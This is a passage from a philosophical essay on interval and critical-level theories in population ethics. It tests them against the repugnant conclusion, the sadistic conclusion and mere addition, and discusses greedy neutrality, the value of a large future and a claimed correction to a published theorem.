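The first verdict is less severe than it sounds, because a tiny gain to existing people overturns it. Let the endpoints be 0 and 2, and suppose that a million neutral lives are added while existing people gain $b$ units of utility in total. At critical level $c$ the change in score is $b-1{,}000{,}000\,c$. If $b$ is positive, the change is positive for critical levels close enough to zero, so the larger population is no longer worse. A gain of 0.001 for one person is enough if nobody else is affected. The open set therefore counts adding neutral lives as worse only when existing people gain nothing in total, whereas the closed set does so only when they lose utility in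 total.

There is a better argument for the open set's verdict than the one from closeness. Adding a neutral life is a loss at every critical level above zero, makes no difference at level zero, and is a gain at none. If we apply strong Pareto to critical levels instead of people, an addition that is worse at some levels and better at none is worse overall. Rabinowicz's account of value counts against that verdict, because it allows a person who adopts level zero to be indifferent. So the answer depends on whether zero is a permissible critical level or only the limit of the permissible ones.

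Rabinowicz's reason for keeping the range from going below zero also favors including zero. The reason concerns lives that are worse than non-existence for the people who live them, and a neutral life is not worse than non-existence, so it gives no ground for excluding zero. It also explains why a tiny difference could matter here, since a life becomes bad for the person living it just below zero.

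Nothing comparable happens at the upper endpoint, where a very good life becomes very slightly better. Rabinowicz expects that boundary to be vague, whereas the lower one may be sharp if it lies exactly at zero and zero is itself a precise level. Someone could therefore include zero but leave out the upper endpoint, because the reason for including zero doesn't apply there. The objection that the resulting half-open set is asymmetric has little force, since the reasons for its two limits also differ.

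## What interval theories imply for the repugnant conclusion and for future populations

The position of the interval's endpoints determines whether an interval theory avoids the repugnant conclusion and whether it favors a large future population, so it matters much more than whether the critical set contains those endpoints. *The structure of critical sets* proves nothing about either question. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga address the first in their companion paper on thresholds. Answering the second requires short derivations and the work of other writers.

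### Three tests for an interval

Besides the repugnant conclusion, population theories usually face two other tests. The *sadistic conclusion*, named by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, is that adding people with lives worse than neutral can be better than adding a possibly different number of people with lives better than neutral. Sakamoto's *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows how average utilitarianism leads to it. Start with ten people at utility 10. Adding a hundred people at 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the person at −1 higher. The other test is *mere addition*, Parfit's principle that adding people whose lives are better than neutral, with no effect on anyone else, never makes the world worse.

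No single critical level passes all three tests, but an interval can. Let it run from $a$ to $b$.

- **Repugnant conclusion.** The upper endpoint decides whether a larger population is better, so $m$ people at a low level $\varepsilon$ can beat $n$ people at a high level $\xi$ only if $m(\varepsilon-b)\ge n(\xi-b)$. If $b$ is positive, choose $\varepsilon$ below it and $\xi$ above it, and the inequality fails however large $m$ is. If $b$ is zero or negative, $\varepsilon-b$ is positive and a large enough $m$ always wins.
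- **Sadistic conclusion.** Consider additions so close to neutral that each new person changes the score by roughly $-c$. If $a$ is positive, every critical level penalizes numbers, so adding one person just below neutral beats adding many just above. If $b$ is negative, every level rewards numbers, and adding many people just below neutral beats adding one just above. If $a\le 0\le b$, the bad addition always scores lower than the good one at levels close enough to zero, so it is never better.
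- **Mere addition.** A new person at a positive level $\mu$ changes the score by $\mu-c$. This can be a loss throughout the interval only if $a$ is positive.

| Position of the interval | Avoids the repugnant conclusion | Avoids the sadistic conclusion | Satisfies mere addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a>0$ | yes | no | no |
| $a\le 0<b$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $b=0$ | no | yes | yes |
| $b<0$ | no | no | yes |

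An interval theory therefore passes all three tests exactly when $a\le 0$ and $b>0$. This holds for both bands and ranges, with or without their endpoints, because none of the three results depends on a tie. Bossert and colleagues reach the same conditions for critical bands in the companion paper, and credit Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson with identifying in 1997 the bands that avoid both unwelcome conclusions.

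### What the theories leave unranked

The tests require less than one might expect. Take the interval from 0 to 4, and compare ten people at 50 with 501 people at 1. The larger population is better at critical level 0, by 501 to 500, but the smaller one is better at level 4, by 460 to −1,503. So the 501 people are not better overall, as the test requires, but they are not worse either. Adding more people at 1 never makes the larger population worse than the ten, who rank higher only if the other population is small enough.

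Many people who find the repugnant conclusion repugnant think that the ten excellent lives are *better* than any number of lives at 1, not just no worse. An interval theory can agree only if its lower endpoint $a$ is at least 1. More generally, a population of excellent lives can be better than every population at some low positive level only if $a$ is positive. The old dilemma then returns, because a theory with a positive $a$ implies the sadistic conclusion and violates mere addition.

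Sakamoto proves a more general result of this kind, covering both complete and incomplete rankings. It requires that adding lives above neutral always be *at least as good* as adding lives below neutral, and that some population be at least as good as every population at some low positive level of well-being. The proof uses four further assumptions: a continuity condition, a preference for equal distributions, the principle that raising everyone's well-being equally is an improvement, and the principle that large enough gains to existing people can make up for adding one neutral life.

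As the good and bad additions shrink toward neutral, continuity implies that adding one neutral life is exactly as good as adding a million. We can then add one neutral life to any excellent population and give the original people enough to make up for it. Replacing that life with a vast number of neutral lives makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Sharing out the total equally makes things no worse and leaves everyone barely above neutral. Raising everyone slightly, to any low level we choose, is an improvement, so the result is better than the excellent population, which is the repugnant conclusion.

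Interval theories escape this theorem by leaving some pairs unranked. With the interval from 0 to 4, adding a hundred people at 1 is not at least as good as adding one person at −1, because at critical level 4 the first addition scores −300 and the second −5. The two additions are non-comparable, which is hard to count as a success in avoiding sadism because most people would say the first is plainly better.

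Thornley also objects to the boundary of the interval. No number of lives at 3.99 is better than one life at 4.01, because at critical level 4 the single life always has the higher score. Such a break would be harmless exactly where lives stop being good for the people who live them, but at most one of the interval's two ends can be there. Thornley imagines lives that contain only some seconds of happiness or only some seconds of suffering. Somewhere among these lives, an interval theory must hold either that no number of lives with slightly less happiness is better than one life with slightly more, or that no number of lives with slightly less suffering is worse than one life with slightly more.

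### Greedy neutrality

Under interval theories, adding people while harming someone else isn't always bad, even when the addition alone is neither good nor bad. This conflicts with what the intuition of neutrality suggests. Suppose that 1,000 people come into existence at utility 3, and the interval runs from 0 to 4. At critical level $c$, the change in score is $1{,}000\,(3-c)$, which lies between −1,000 and +3,000, so the addition is non-comparable with no addition. It remains non-comparable if present people lose any total below 3,000, because the change is still positive at critical level 0. The same holds if they gain any total below 1,000, because the change is still negative at critical level 4.

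Thornley credits this objection to Broome, who calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can swallow up goodness and badness elsewhere, and swallows more as more people are added. Thornley strengthens the objection with lives that contain nothing good or bad, such as lives spent entirely in a coma. With the interval from 0 to 4, a world with a million people at 50 and 26 million such lives is not better than a world with a million people at −50, since at critical level 4 the scores are −58 million and −54 million. Thornley shows that moving the interval does not remove the problem, though Rabinowicz and others accept the greediness.

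Rabinowicz's account of parity makes greediness seem less strange. Someone who adopts critical level 0 should be willing to accept a loss of almost 3,000 to add the new people, and someone who adopts level 4 should be willing to accept a loss of almost 1,000 to prevent their addition. If both attitudes are permissible, no loss between those limits can settle the matter. But on this account, "neutral" means that people may reasonably disagree about whether the addition is good, while the case of the couple who decide not to have a child seemed to support the simpler idea that the addition doesn't count either way.

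### A threshold that does not grow

The companion paper contains a theory that is much less greedy. In the general class of theories that Bossert and colleagues study there, each population is scored at one fixed critical level $\alpha$. A population $u$ is at least as good as $v$ only if its score exceeds $v$'s by at least a threshold $h(k)$, or in some theories by more than $h(k)$, where $k$ is the difference in population size. The threshold is zero for populations of the same size.

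If the threshold is proportional to the difference in size, $h(k)=\beta k$, the result is an ordinary interval theory with endpoints $\alpha-\beta$ and $\alpha+\beta$. The interval from 0 to 4 corresponds to $\alpha=2$ and a threshold of 2 per person. Bossert and colleagues also propose a constant threshold, $h(k)=\delta$ for every $k$ above zero. Adding $k$ people at the same level is then non-comparable only if that level is within about $\delta/k$ of $\alpha$. With $\alpha=\delta=2$, the critical set for one new person still runs from 0 to 4, but for 1,000 it runs only from 1.998 to 2.002. Adding 1,000 people at 3 is an improvement even if present people lose 998 units, but makes the world worse if they lose 1,002.

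The constant threshold nevertheless cannot pass all three tests. Mere addition requires $\delta$ to be at least $\alpha k$ for every $k$, which is impossible if $\alpha$ is positive. Avoiding the sadistic conclusion requires $\delta\ge|\alpha|k$ for every $k$, so $\alpha$ must be zero. But with $\alpha=0$ the repugnant conclusion follows. If $\delta=2$, then 50,200 people at 0.01 have a total of 502, which is 2 more than the total for ten people at 50. One more person at 0.01 takes the difference above the threshold, and the same calculation works for any other positive levels.

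This contradicts Theorem 5 of the companion paper. According to the theorem, when $\alpha$ is zero or negative, a theory avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if $h(k)>-\alpha k$ for every $k$. A constant positive threshold with $\alpha=0$ meets that condition. The mistake is in the last step of the proof, which Bossert and colleagues describe as straightforward. That step requires a single positive number $\bar\xi$ such that $h(k)/k>\bar\xi-\alpha$ for all $k$ at once, but the theorem's condition guarantees only that $h(k)/k$ is above $-\alpha$ for each $k$ separately. With a constant threshold, $h(k)/k$ falls toward zero, so no such number exists. The correct condition is that the greatest lower bound of $h(k)/k$ is above $-\alpha$. Corollary 2, which combines the three tests, needs the same correction. The results for critical bands are unaffected because $h(k)/k$ is always $\beta$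 for those theories.

The corrected condition also shows why greediness is hard to remove. If $\alpha$ is positive, mere addition requires a threshold of at least $\alpha$ per person added. If $\alpha$ is zero or negative, avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires $h(k)/k$ to stay above some positive number. In both cases the threshold has to grow at least in proportion to the number of people added, so any theory in this class that passes all three tests is greedy, and adding more people can offset a larger loss.

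### The value of a large future

An enormous number of people might live if humanity survives. Suppose there would be $N$ of them, with average utility $w$, and that present people fare the same either way. Adding these future people changes the score by $N(w-c)$. Whatever the size of $N$, their existence makes the world better if $w$ is above $b$, worse if $w$ is below $a$, and neither better nor worse if $w$ is strictly between them.

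If the interval runs from 0 to 4 and future people have an average wellbeing of 5, even 1,000 of them are worth at least 1,000 units, so creating them would justify any smaller loss to people alive now. If their average is 3, no future population, however large, is better than none. Greediness then extends to almost any loss. With $10^{16}$ future people at 3, the eight billion people alive today could each lose more than three million units, and the world would still be no worse than one in which humanity dies out and they lose nothing.

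This complicates what Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call arguments from astronomical scale. These are arguments that the far future matters far more than the present because it could contain far more individuals. Nick Bostrom, whom they cite, estimates that a civilization that settled the stars could support at least $10^{32}$ human lives of a century each. Tarsney and Thomas observe that theories which add up a value for each life almost always make the stakes astronomical, but that the value can be negative. If $10^{32}$ lives have an average wellbeing of 3, their total value ranges from $-10^{32}$ to $3\times10^{32}$ as the critical level varies from 4 to 0. Almost every level in that range makes the future matter enormously, but the total is positive for levels below 3 and negative for levels above 3.

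Replacing critical levels with average utilitarianism doesn't avoid the issue. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if the population unaffected by a choice is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks the options as critical-level utilitarianism would with that population's average utility as the critical level. They argue that the actual unaffected population, which includes past people and animals, is much larger than the present human population.

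Whether future lives would be good enough is partly an empirical question. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that Parfit, who was hopeful, wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. Mogensen also counts every being that matters morally in its own right, and most of these have always been non-human animals. If animals should be counted, $w$ depends heavily on how well they live, and an average just above neutral would be too low for an interval theory with a substantially positive $b$.

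### Survival or better lives

In practice, people can only change the chances of survival, so interval theories have to rank risky prospects. The natural extension compares expected scores at every critical level in the interval. Thornley applies it to a donor who can spend £1 billion either on reducing the risk of human extinction this century from 10 percent or on raising the average welfare of future people from 10 to 10.01. If humanity survives, there will be $10^{16}$ future people. Thornley puts the reduced risk at 9.99 percent, but the calculation uses 9.9 percent, and the example works only with 9.9 percent.

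At critical level 0, reducing the risk has the higher value, $9.01\times10^{16}$ against $9.009\times10^{16}$. At level 4, raising the average has the higher value, $5.409\times10^{16}$ against $5.406\times10^{16}$. The two donations are therefore non-comparable under the interval from 0 to 4. They tie at critical level 1, so reducing the risk is better under any interval entirely below 1, and raising the average is better under any interval entirely above 1. The future people in this example are all expected to live far above the upper endpoint, which makes their survival good but isn't enough to make reducing the risk the better donation.

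### Can an interval survive risk?

Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), in *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, give this extension an axiomatic basis. Their main ethical assumption, Personal Good, applies when each possible person has the same chance of existing under two lotteries. The lotteries are equally good if each person's prospects, given that they exist, are the same in both. One lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. Together with standard assumptions about risk and a complete ranking of outcomes that contain the same people, Personal Good leads to a rule that compares lotteries by their expected scores at every level in a critical set. The scores may give extra weight to the badly off.

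They then add a principle called Negative Dominance: if no possible outcome of one lottery is at least as good as any possible outcome of another, the first lottery is not better. This eliminates the interval and leaves a single critical level. Their proof uses a pair of lotteries like these, with numbers chosen here for the interval from 0 to 4:

- In the first lottery, a coin toss decides between a world with Ann at 2 and Ben and Carl at 2.1, and a world with Ann alone at 2.
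- In the second, it decides between a world with Ann and Ben at 2, and a world with Ann and Carl at 2.

Ann is certain to exist with welfare 2 under both lotteries. Ben and Carl each have an even chance of existing under either lottery, but they fare better under the first, so Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. Its expected score is also higher by 0.1 at every critical level. But the world of three and the world with Ann alone are each non-comparable with both worlds of two, so Negative Dominance implies that the first lottery is *not* better.

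Lederman and colleagues find it hard to explain how one lottery could be better than another when none of its outcomes is even as good as any outcome of the other. They acknowledge that one could resist the argument by rejecting Negative Dominance, rejecting Personal Good on egalitarian grounds, denying that the same possible person can be identified in different outcomes, or refusing to draw conclusions about outcomes from principles about lotteries.

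The seriousness of the problem depends on what non-comparability means. On Broome's later view, there is one critical level with a vague location. If it is below 2.2, the world of three is better than either world of two, and if it is above 2, the world with Ann alone is better than either world of two. At least one of these conditions holds wherever the level is, so it is definitely true that some outcome of the first lottery is better than some outcome of the second, although it may be indefinite which. Negative Dominance then raises no problem, as long as one applies it to each possible location. If non-comparability is a real relation between worlds, a defender of the interval cannot give this reply and has to reject one of the principles.

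### Counting lives

Lederman and colleagues' result does not determine which single level should replace the interval. Thornley argues for zero, which is the total view, because any other level makes it matter too much where one life ends and another begins. Suppose Emile has lived a stretch worth 5 when a machine replaces some of his cells with those of a new person, Leah, and whoever walks out lives a stretch worth 4. If the machine replaces only a few cells, the result is one life worth 9, which is better than the life worth 8 that Emile would have if he skipped the machine. If it replaces all of them, there are two lives, worth 5 and 4. With the interval from 0 to 4, that outcome is not even better than Emile alone at 6, because at critical level 4 the two lives score 1 in total and Emile alone scores 2. So if there is a sharp line between the same life and a new one, replacing a few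 more cells changes the ranking.

Defenders might reply that identity matters, so a change in identity should affect the ranking. Thornley answers that something so fragile can't matter so much. Defenders might instead deny that a life is worth the sum of its parts. But a penalty for living longer that canceled the effect at one critical level wouldn't cancel it at another.

A more promising reply is to phase in the subtraction as the person changes. Thornley objects that the ranking may then depend on facts about the distant past. A scientist can create either a duplicate of Tutankhamun with a life worth 9 or a stranger with a life worth 10. Creating the stranger is better if the duplicate's life is new, but the two options are non-comparable if it continues Tutankhamun's life. The scientist might therefore need to know how closely the duplicate's memories and desires match Tutankhamun's,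 although avoiding such research was supposed to be an advantage of existence independence.

One can avoid that by holding that a life never resumes once it has stopped. But then a wonderful life that stopped and restarted every few moments would count as many short lives, and a large enough population of such lives would not be better than a population of awful ones. Brains that split in two raise a similar problem. If the theory subtracts a critical level for each new branch, a population of good but constantly splitting lives may not be better than a population of awful lives. If it subtracts nothing, the repugnant conclusion returns for branches that are barely worth living.

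Thornley concludes that people should become more confident in the total view and put more effort into ensuring that humanity survives. In the donation example, a critical level of zero does favor reducing the risk of extinction. Blinking and splitting are so remote that they count little against a theory meant for ordinary lives, but Emile's case is harder to dismiss because it needs only a small physical change. The total view avoids the problem by treating one life worth 9 as equally good as two lives worth 5 and 4. It therefore also treats Emile living on as equally good as Leah taking his place at the same level. Anyone who thinks that the replacement would be a loss has a reason to let the number of lives count.
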